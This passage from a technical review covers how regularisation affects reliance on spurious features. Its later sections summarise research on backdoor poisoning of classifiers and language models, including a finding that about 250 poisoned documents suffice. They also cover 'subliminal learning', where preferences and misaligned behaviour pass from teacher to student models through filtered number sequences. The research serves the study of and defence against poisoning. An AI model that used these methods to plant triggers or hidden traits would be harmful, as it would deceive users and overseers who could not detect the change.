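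Giving some training examples more weight in the loss can stop having an effect once a network fits its training data perfectly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton gave some classes up to 256 times the weight of others. After enough training, most of these weightings had no visible effect, but an L2 penalty restored some of it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) offers an explanation. A strong L2 penalty or early stopping keeps the network's parameters from growing without limit, so it never reaches the max-margin classifier, where loss weights no longer matter. A replication on CIFAR-10, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that L2 restored the effect only when the training classes were balanced. This suggests that L2 may not help much in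 datasets with rare groups, though all three papers studied classes rather than spurious features.

### Weight decay under standard training

A penalty can help under standard training, so the objective does not explain everything. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s with a range of weight-decay strengths on four image datasets. On CelebA, the network with no weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy after standard training, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after last-layer retraining.

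Weight decay had evidently made the final layer rely less on gender without improving how well the activations encoded hair colour. On Waterbirds, too, the network without weight decay did worse before retraining but was close to the best afterwards. Weight decay seemed to produce better features only on a set of satellite photographs.

Group DRO showed the same pattern. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for standard training. After last-layer retraining, group DRO reached 90.0% and standard training 91.1%. Early stopping also made a large difference to some networks' accuracy, but little difference after last-layer retraining.

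These results show that regularisation changed the use of the core feature more than its encoding. They do not show whether it changed the encoding of the spurious feature, because last-layer retraining measures how well a network can recognise hair colour, not how clearly its activations reveal gender. Pretraining also limits what can be learned from Waterbirds, because weight decay had little opportunity to change features already learned from ImageNet. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy after Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer, compared with 92.9% for one that had trained on it.

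### When regularisation hides the core feature

Data augmentation is also a form of regularisation, and random erasing, which blanks out a random block of each training image, may have strengthened a spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues tried five augmentation policies on Waterbirds. Random erasing lowered worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining and gave the clearest encoding of the background of the five. A classifier trained to read the background from the network's activations had a worst-group accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 91.4% for a network trained without augmentation. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence by itself.

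The proposed explanation is still plausible. The bird occupies a small part of the image, so an erased block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background. In the two-input example, the best weights without erasing or a penalty are 1 on the bird and 0 on the background. If erasing removes the bird from one image in five and never removes the background, the best weights become 0.54 and 0.51. A deep network could instead learn to use the background only when the bird is missing, but it would still have to encode the background.

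### A penalty against a misleading patch

Weight decay had a much larger effect in a study of feature-attribution training. This method uses masks to mark the irrelevant parts of each input and penalises the network when its output is sensitive to them. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) tested several versions on images of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in a random corner. The shade of the patch matched the digit in every training image but had no relation to it in testing.

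Standard training without weight decay reached 22.4% worst-group accuracy, while the oldest attribution method, which also uses weight decay, reached 85.4%. The method's masks seem to explain little of this gap, because when the team supplied masks for fewer and fewer images and kept weight decay the same, the accuracy of the methods that used weight decay barely changed.

They then varied both weight decay and the share of images with masks. For most methods, accuracy on the digits did not depend on the share of images with masks, but fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its best value in either direction. So weight decay probably accounts for much of the gain that seems to come from the masks. One new method, which limits the worst possible change in the network's sensitivity to the patch, needed no weight decay, reached 94.7%, and failed only when it had no masks. On skin images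 with larger patches, masks mattered slightly more, but weight decay still had a strong effect.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a penalty creates reliance on spurious features. The penalty may have helped by discouraging the large weights that the network probably needed to tell ten shades of grey apart in a patch of a few pixels. The strokes of a digit cover much more of the image, so smaller weights are probably enough to recognise them. The penalty cannot have helped by preventing the network from memorising exceptions, because the training set contained none.

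A linear example shows how this could work. Suppose the spurious input is always one tenth of the label, while the core input is the label plus noise with variance 0.25. The table shows each input's average contribution to the output when the label is 1.

| Penalty λ | Core contribution | Spurious contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
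| 1 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Without a penalty, the model relies entirely on the spurious cue, but with a moderate penalty it relies almost entirely on the core cue. A stronger penalty reduces its reliance on both. If the two inputs had values of the same size, the spurious cue would still contribute 0.72 at λ = 0.1, compared with 0.21 for the core cue.

An L2 penalty moves reliance towards whichever cue needs smaller weights. In Bombari and Mondelli's theory, that cue is a simple spurious feature, such as a plain blue background, so the penalty increases reliance on it. If the spurious feature is a small patch, the core feature may need smaller weights, and the penalty would then reduce reliance on the patch. This explanation is a conjecture, which researchers could test by varying patch size and weight decay strength together.

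The size of the penalty on a feature does not reliably indicate its relevance, however, and Ghitu and colleagues point out that weight decay also hampers the learning of core features. On photographs of skin lesions, a network they trained with the oldest attribution method became insensitive to both the relevant and the irrelevant parts of the image. Its average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 82.0% for standard training.

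### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, treat a large learning rate as implicit regularisation. They trained most of their networks from random weights, usually with no explicit penalty, until the networks classified every training image correctly. In one dataset, each digit had a colour that matched its label in 97.5% of training images. That link did not hold in the test images.

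Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. It ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% for a ResNet-18 and from 55.7% to 86.4% for a ResNet-50, but only from 72.7% to 76.1% for a simple fully connected network. The learning rate thus mattered more in the more flexible networks, which suggests that any effect of spare capacity depends on how the network trains.

The team also compared learning rates with explicit penalties in a ResNet-18. Each range below runs from the worst setting to the best.

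| What they varied | Coloured digits | Digit joined to a photograph | Two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% | 88.1–96.4% |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% | 86.8–97.1% |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3% | 24.7–46.1% | 87.6–95.9% |
| L2 penalty with a large learning rate | 92.2–94.3% | 46.9–48.3% | 96.7–97.8% |

A well-chosen L2 penalty did almost as well as a large learning rate, and combining the two did best. L1 and L2 penalties also had very similar effects, although in the two-input theory L2 spreads weight over correlated cues and L1 does not. This suggests that spreading weight was not the main effect of the L2 penalty in these networks.

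Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large learning rates to confident mistakes. A network first learns the colour, and large steps quickly increase the size of its outputs. This makes it very confident in the wrong answer on the exceptions, which then dominate the loss. Suppose 2.5% of examples are exceptions and the network judges by colour alone in a two-class task. If its outputs favour the colour's class by 1, the exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss, rising to 62% at 3 and 95% at 5. Training then resembles reweighted training, but without group labels.

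Across several datasets, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. This correlation supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it. An L2 penalty should weaken the mechanism because it keeps outputs small, yet it also improved accuracy. The two forms of regularisation probably reduce reliance on unintended features in different ways.

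Large learning rates changed the network's features as well as its final layer. Neurons in the last hidden layer responded more selectively to the intended classes. Izmailov and colleagues' findings on weight decay differ, perhaps because their networks started with ImageNet features. When Barsbey and colleagues used a pretrained network on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

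### How far memorisation explains the difference

When training uses group labels, the best-supported explanation for why a penalty helps is that it stops the network from fitting every training example. Group DRO worked well on CelebA only once the network could no longer fit them all. Early stopping helped as much as an L2 penalty, which suggests that the imperfect fit mattered more than small weights.

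*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in linear models, using a ridge penalty to avoid a perfect fit can lower robust risk (the error under worst-case changes to the inputs) even when the labels contain no noise. The theorem does not concern rare groups, but it shows that a penalty can do more than stop a model from fitting mislabelled examples.

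Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the grey-patch dataset had no exceptions to memorise, and the networks trained with large learning rates relied less on colour even though they fitted all their training images. No experiment described here separated the two effects by varying the penalty while holding the fit to the exceptions constant.

### Below or above the peak

In the theory of ridge regression, the covariance C rises with the penalty, peaks and then falls. Deep networks may already be past the peak before any explicit penalty is added, so that adding one only reduces C. The implicit penalty in very wide models could have this effect, and Bombari and Mondelli's two-layer networks did have a substantial C with almost no explicit penalty.

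But some evidence suggests that a stronger penalty can increase reliance on unintended features. When Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the penalty under standard training on CelebA, average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8% while worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. Ridge theory predicts this trade-off when the penalty is below the level at which reliance peaks. In the grey-patch results, by contrast, resistance to the patch was greatest at a moderate penalty, where ridge theory would predict the strongest reliance.

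Worst-group accuracy could get worse as C improves, which complicates the comparison. This could happen because the spurious cue's share of the output can keep growing after C has peaked. None of these studies of larger networks measured C, so where their networks lie relative to the peak is a conjecture.

### Weights, activations and outputs

A penalty's effect may also depend on where it acts. Spectral decoupling, which penalises the network's outputs, greatly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA in the work on gradient starvation. In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an L2 penalty on the final layer's weights with a penalty on the activations that feed into it. One part of the activation penalty favours activations that vary in only a few independent directions, and the other limits their squared size.

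Under standard training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.9% with the weight penalty and 79.8% with the activation penalty, compared with 70.0% in earlier studies that used the same kind of network without either penalty. On CelebA, it was 44.8% with the weight penalty and 52.6% with the activation penalty, compared with 45.0% in the earlier studies. However, each part of the activation penalty alone gave only about 44% on CelebA, so moving the penalty from weights to activations was not enough. Combining the parts also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA under reweighted training, from 83.3% to 90.2%. On Waterbirds, average accuracy under standard training was about 90% with either penalty, compared with 97.1% in the earlier studies.

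Wen and colleagues' theory shows how an L2 penalty can preserve weak cues. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and unpenalised weights of 0.8 and 0.2. An L1 penalty alone removes the weaker input once the penalty strength reaches 0.38. Adding an L2 penalty of strength 1 raises that threshold to 0.87. Wen and colleagues present this as a way to keep useful features, but the calculation would be the same if the weaker input were spurious.

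In their synthetic data, adding an L2 penalty to an L1 penalty made the model keep more of both the core features (65%, up from 51%) and the spurious ones (44%, up from 32%). Yet its squared error in an unfamiliar setting fell from 12.8 to 11.8, compared with 63.9 for a model with no penalty. Much of the improvement over the model with no penalty must have come from less overfitting, since the error on new data from familiar settings also fell, from 29.3 to about 3. A penalty can therefore improve accuracy under changed conditions even while the model keeps more spurious features, so better accuracy does not by itself show that the model relies on them less.

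### The gap in the evidence on dropout

There is much less evidence about dropout. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, unlike L2, did not restore the effect of loss weights, and the 2025 replication had the same result. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* suggests that this is because dropout does not stop a network's weights from growing. That may not hold generally, since Helmbold and Long proved that the dropout penalty in a linear model can grow without limit when two features conflict.

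Networks trained with ordinary dropout can still memorise their training data. The BERT models of Sagawa and colleagues used dropout and still reached 99.9% accuracy on their worst training group on MultiNLI, but only 65.7% on new examples from the worst group. In experiments described earlier, dropout before the last layer did not stop a network from using a coloured square, and dropout could reduce the number of features in small networks. None of these studies varied the dropout rate on Waterbirds or CelebA while measuring both the encoding and the use of the spurious feature. The closest test is random erasing, which removes parts of the image rather than units inside the network.

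## Does spare capacity let in signals planted in the training data?

Natural correlations make it hard to isolate the effect of capacity, because a background can differ from a bird in size, simplicity and predictive power at once. Researchers have more control over planted signals, and studying them has also produced a more precise definition of spare capacity than the number of parameters.

### Capacity left over after the correct rule

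In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) analyse backdoor attacks on classifiers with two labels. An attacker takes examples of one class, marks them in a way that doesn't change their true class, gives them the other class's label and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if the trained classifier still does well on ordinary examples but gives most marked ones the attacker's label. For example, a spam filter might work normally except on emails that contain the mark, so testing it on ordinary emails would not reveal the attack.

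Their measure of vulnerability is memorisation capacity. Let *h* be the correct rule and *H* the set of all rules that a model could express. Take *k* non-overlapping sets of inputs. The model can memorise these sets on top of *h* if, for each of the 2^*k* ways to label the sets, some rule in *H* produces those labels and agrees with *h* on ordinary data with probability 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest *k* for which such sets exist. Ordinary data must fall in these sets with probability 0, since otherwise changing a set's label would reduce accuracy.

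The standard measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of individual inputs that a model can label in every possible way. Memorisation capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, because picking one input from each of the *k* sets gives *k* inputs that the model can label in every way. But memorisation capacity can be much smaller, because it measures only the freedom that remains once the model classifies ordinary data correctly.

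Suppose a classifier with two weights labels an email by the sign of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 for legitimate email and −1 for spam, and *x*₂ is 0 in all ordinary email. The weights (1, 0), (1, 3) and (1, −3) classify ordinary email equally well, but on a spam email marked with *x*₂ = 1 their outputs are −1, 2 and −4. Changing the second weight can give marked emails either label without affecting ordinary email, so the memorisation capacity is 1.

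Now suppose both numbers vary over the whole range from −1 to 1 in ordinary email, and the correct label is still the sign of *x*₁. The weights (1, 3) now misclassify an ordinary email at (−0.5, 0.5), and any other nonzero *w*₂ also causes some errors. The memorisation capacity is therefore 0, although the classifier still has two weights and a VC dimension of 2. Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier with *d* inputs has a memorisation capacity of at least *d* − *s* if ordinary data vary in only *s* dimensions, but 0 if the data fill a convex region of the input space.

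"Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning" proves that a backdoor is possible if the memorisation capacity is at least 1 and impossible if it is 0. This capacity counts only sets that the attacker could produce by marking examples. If it is *k*, an attacker could plant *k* different marks at once. The number of planted examples that guarantees success depends on the VC dimension and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples. A model that fits the whole training set also fits the planted examples, and if there are enough of them, it will give the attacker's label to most new examples with the mark.

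Real networks probably almost always meet this condition. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so a network can assign arbitrary labels to many other inputs without changing how it labels ordinary images. The theorems also assume that training finds a rule with no errors on the training set. They don't imply that a network with spare capacity becomes easier to attack as it grows.

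Another of their results shows that regularisation can keep a linear classifier from fitting planted examples. Suppose the classifier can separate the ordinary classes by a margin γ, and the mark moves an example by at most γ. If training limits the length of the weight vector to 1/γ, the mark can change the classifier's score by at most 1. Fitting a planted example requires raising its score from −1 or below to at least +1, a change of at least 2. With enough data, training therefore cannot fit all the examples, which is a sign that someone has tampered with the data. Without the limit, a large weight on the mark could fit them all.

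### How few examples are enough

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) tested how rare a planted pattern can be and still be learned. In three collections of 50,000 or 60,000 small pictures, the researchers added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class without changing any labels. No other class had the pattern, so unlike in Waterbirds there were no exceptions to memorise. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the network's estimated probability of that class by at least 10 percentage points.

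When the pattern was strong random noise covering the whole image, three training examples were enough to raise this count significantly on all three datasets, and sometimes one was enough. Small patches were harder to learn, and ResNets hardly learned them at all. The networks relied more on patterns that changed an image's pixel values by a larger amount. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed about the same, so measuring it would not reveal that a network had learned the pattern.

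Natural patterns could have the same effect. Yang and colleagues removed all images with a certain setting, such as autumn scenery, from a photograph collection, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs was enough to make a pretrained ResNet-50 misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that setting as that kind of object.

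Their theoretical model, a linear regression with an L2 penalty, helps explain why so few examples are enough. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the core input equals the label plus noise with variance 0.5. A second input is 10 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise, plus noise with variance 0.01, and the pattern appears only with the label +1. Without the penalty, their equations show that adding the pattern to an example raises the output by 0.34 if one training example in 100 has the pattern, 0.30 if one in 1,000 does, and 0.17 if one in 10,000 does. Making the pattern a hundred times rarer only halves its effect, because a strong pattern stands out from the noise even when it is rare.

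The same equations show what a penalty does. The table gives the increase in output when one training example in 1,000 has the pattern.

| Penalty λ | Core input with noise | Core input that equals the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the core input is noisy, the pattern carries useful information, and the penalty reduces the model's reliance on it. The pattern is usually absent, so its input has a variance of only about 0.11, and a penalty of 0.1 shrinks its weight considerably. When the core input predicts the label perfectly, the penalty instead creates a small reliance on the pattern, which rises and then falls, as in the ridge theory of correlated features. The two columns suggest that the effect of a penalty depends on whether the pattern adds useful information to the core input.

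In the trained networks, a suitable amount of weight decay lowered reliance on the pattern with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Adding random noise to the training images also helped. Capping the size of each gradient helped only when it also lowered accuracy, and none of these methods removed the reliance completely.

Yang and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes. Fully connected networks with about 200,000 to 930,000 weights relied on the patterns to a similar degree, as did ResNets with 270,000 to 1.7 million. A VGG network with 134 million weights was slightly less affected than the ResNets. Yang and colleagues note that this differs from the 2020 finding that larger networks rely more on spurious features, and suggest that the type of correlation may explain the difference. Even their smallest network had more than three weights per training image, so the comparison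 does not cover networks without spare capacity.

### Poisoned documents and language model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used more text for larger models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern held when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

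The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered, rather than their share of the data. In Manoj and Blum's theorem, too, the number of planted examples required does not depend on the number of clean ones. It does grow with the VC dimension, but this does not show that larger models need more poison, because the theorem gives a number that is sufficient for any method of fitting the data, and actual training may need far fewer examples.

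At the 3.6 bits per parameter mentioned earlier, the largest of these models could store only about 0.18 bits per training token, so it was far from overparametrised. A network evidently needs only enough capacity to store one more rule to learn a planted trigger, and this requirement is much closer to memorisation capacity than to overparametrisation.

Model size and the amount of clean data increased together in the experiment, so it does not rule out an effect of size. Larger models might learn a trigger from fewer examples, while additional clean text might make it harder to learn, and these effects could cancel out. Training models of different sizes on the same text would separate the two effects. Finding the size below which a network cannot learn the trigger would also require testing much smaller models.

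### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A signal can also get into training data without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

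Other preferences passed from teacher to student in the same way. So did misaligned behaviour, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations such as 666. Traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning. Transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained patterns specific to the model rather than a hidden meaning that any reader could recover.

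Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let *J* be the list of how much the output changes per unit of change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*·Δ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction (*J*·Δ)*J*. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

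(*J*·Δ)²,

which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input was.

For example, suppose training changed two of the teacher's weights by 3 and 1, and some unrelated input has *J* = (1, 2). The teacher's output on that input rises by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so the student's step is proportional to 5*J* = (5, 10). The inner product of this step with the teacher's change, (3, 1), is 25. Because this is positive, the step moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, though it doesn't copy the teacher exactly, since it changes the second weight more than the first.

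The theorem holds for networks of any size and does not require regularisation, but it covers only one small gradient step and does not show how much of a particular trait the student will acquire. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, trained a small image network over many steps and found that the gradient from imitating the teacher stayed weakly aligned with the gradient that would teach the trait directly. When they removed the aligned part from each update, the student imitated the teacher's outputs just as well but acquired much less of the trait.

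One attempt to prevent the transfer penalised the student early in training for moving away from the original model, but this did not effectively suppress the trait.

### Learning digits from noise

The image experiments use handwritten digits and a network with two sets of outputs. Ten class outputs predict the digit, and a few auxiliary outputs have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits through its class outputs alone. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Cloud and colleagues found that the student could then classify digits, although it had never trained on a digit or a class output.

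The auxiliary outputs can carry this information because they are weighted sums of the same hidden activations that the class outputs use. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which changes its auxiliary outputs even when the input is noise. To match those outputs, the student has to change its hidden layers in a similar way. The student's class outputs can then use these changes because their weights are still close to the teacher's.

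Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, tested which parts of the student and teacher networks have to match. They gave the student new random weights in one part at a time. With new weights in the hidden layers, the student still learned to classify digits if there were enough auxiliary outputs. New weights for the auxiliary outputs greatly weakened the effect, and new weights for the class outputs eliminated it. Students with one layer more or fewer, or with a convolutional design, could also learn from the teacher as long as their output weights matched the teacher's.

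So compatible output weights matter more in these networks than a fully shared starting point. The auxiliary weights determine whether the student learns hidden activations like the teacher's, and the class weights determine whether it can use them to recognise digits. A student with the wrong class weights might therefore encode the digits but be unable to use that information.

Brockers and colleagues varied the width of the student's first hidden layer. When the layer was too narrow, the student could not match the teacher. When it was much too wide, the student matched the teacher on the noise images it trained on but not on new ones, and it mostly failed to learn the digits. Spare capacity weakened the unintended signal here, because the student could imitate the teacher on the training images without learning the function that produced the teacher's outputs.

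In another test they widened the last hidden layer of both networks together. The student's accuracy first rose and then collapsed, while the teacher's stayed high. In very wide layers, noisy gradients moved the output weights, mainly those of the student's auxiliary outputs, away from the starting values the two networks shared. Keeping these weights fixed greatly slowed the decline. Part of the harm from width therefore came from the networks' outputs becoming incompatible, rather than from memorising the noise.

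### One direction in a language model

A language model has no separate auxiliary outputs, since it uses the same vocabulary for numbers and for animals. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the trait passes through a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They averaged the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction.

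Adding this direction to a model without the instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait. Removing it from a teacher that had the instruction stopped nearly all the transfer. In a trained student, undoing the change along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the trait's effect on behaviour, leaving the rest unexplained.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them, adding the direction never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The account would also explain why transfer depends on a shared base model, since the same direction has different side effects on the numbers that different models produce.

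Only a small part of the data seems to carry the signal. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to rare positions where teachers with different biases would choose different tokens. Excluding these tokens from training removed most of the transfer. Fine-tuning a single early layer was enough for a student to acquire the trait, so the trait needs little capacity.

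Later training can also matter. Common optimisers keep a running average of recent gradients, which still affects the weights after the data change. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, copied only this average from a student trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers into one trained on neutral numbers. The second student's outputs did not change at first, but differences appeared in its weights and activations as it trained on other data. Depending on how training continued, the same copied average could make owl answers more likely, make them less likely or have no effect on their likelihood.

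### Lower rank, stronger transfer

Most of these experiments fine-tune language models with LoRA, the type of adapter described earlier. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices to each original weight matrix. Their shared width, called the rank, is the number of independent directions in which the original matrix can change. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts only 8,000. Changing the rank therefore changes the capacity for learning the new data but not the underlying model.

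Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reported that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. A student trained to pick up a preference for wolves gave wolf answers 50% of the time at rank 32, but only 1% at rank 2 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. They found no transfer with full fine-tuning. The trait also depended on context. When they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, its share of wolf answers at rank 32 fell to 13%.

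Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the decline at low ranks. Smaller adapters need larger learning rates, and when the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

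They suspected that low rank worked because it is a form of regularisation, so they tried other forms. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-256 adapter barely acquired the preference. With a well-chosen L1 or L2 penalty, it acquired the preference at least about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter without one. L1 worked as well as L2, so the benefit probably doesn't come from spreading weight over correlated features. Penalties also strengthened transfer when the training data were the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, with all detectable references to its preference removed.

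Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates and penalties that produced the most transfer, excluding only learning rates that made the student's writing incoherent. Their results therefore show how strong the transfer can become under favourable settings. An engineer who tuned the same penalty for another purpose might see a smaller effect.

Training on more new sequences also strengthened the transfer, but training for longer on the same ones did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these changes favour simpler solutions, and that in this setting simpler solutions express the teacher's preference more strongly.

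A small calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how this could work. Suppose the teacher's bias shifts the correct output on each of *N* training examples by the same amount. A student could reproduce the shift through one common weight that acts on every example, or through a separate weight for each example that acts *s* times as strongly. Only the common weight affects new inputs. Among the solutions that fit every example exactly, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights gives the common weight this share of the shift:

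*N* / (*N* + *s*²).

If *s* is 100, the share is 9% with 1,000 examples, 50% with 10,000 and 91% with 100,000. If *s* is 10, it is 91% with only 1,000 examples. More trainable weights may make individual examples easier for a student to memorise, which corresponds to a larger *s*. The student would then need more data for the common solution to dominate. Repeating the same examples would not help because *N* would stay the same. Measuring memorisation in low-rank and fully fine-tuned students would show whether this happens in language models.

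An L2 penalty on an adapter may work much like a low rank. Penalising the squared weights of the adapter's two matrices is equivalent to penalising the sum of the update's strengths along its independent directions, which favours updates that use few directions. The steering-vector account fits this explanation, since a student could learn the trait through a change in a single direction.

Rank mattered less in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which trained a model that handles both text and images on 100,000 number sequences. The students' likelihood of giving the teacher's preferred answer rose by almost the same amount at rank 256 as at rank 8. Fully fine-tuned students also generated pictures of cats more often than the original model did. The larger training set may explain why rank mattered less, as the calculation above would suggest, but the model and the measure of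 transfer were also different.

Penalties had opposite effects on the two kinds of planted signal. Weight decay made image networks rely less on a rare pattern, while L1 and L2 penalties helped language models acquire a teacher's preference. The difference may come from how many examples each signal affects. A rare pattern affects only a few, so a model gains little by keeping a large weight on it. The teacher's preference slightly affects the whole dataset, so one small change to the student can help it fit many examples. However, none of these experiments tested both signals in the same network.

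None of them varied dropout either. Dropout could weaken a planted signal by making memorisation harder, or strengthen it by favouring a change that many examples share. Repeating the number-sequence experiment at several dropout rates, with the rank and the data held fixed, would test this directly.
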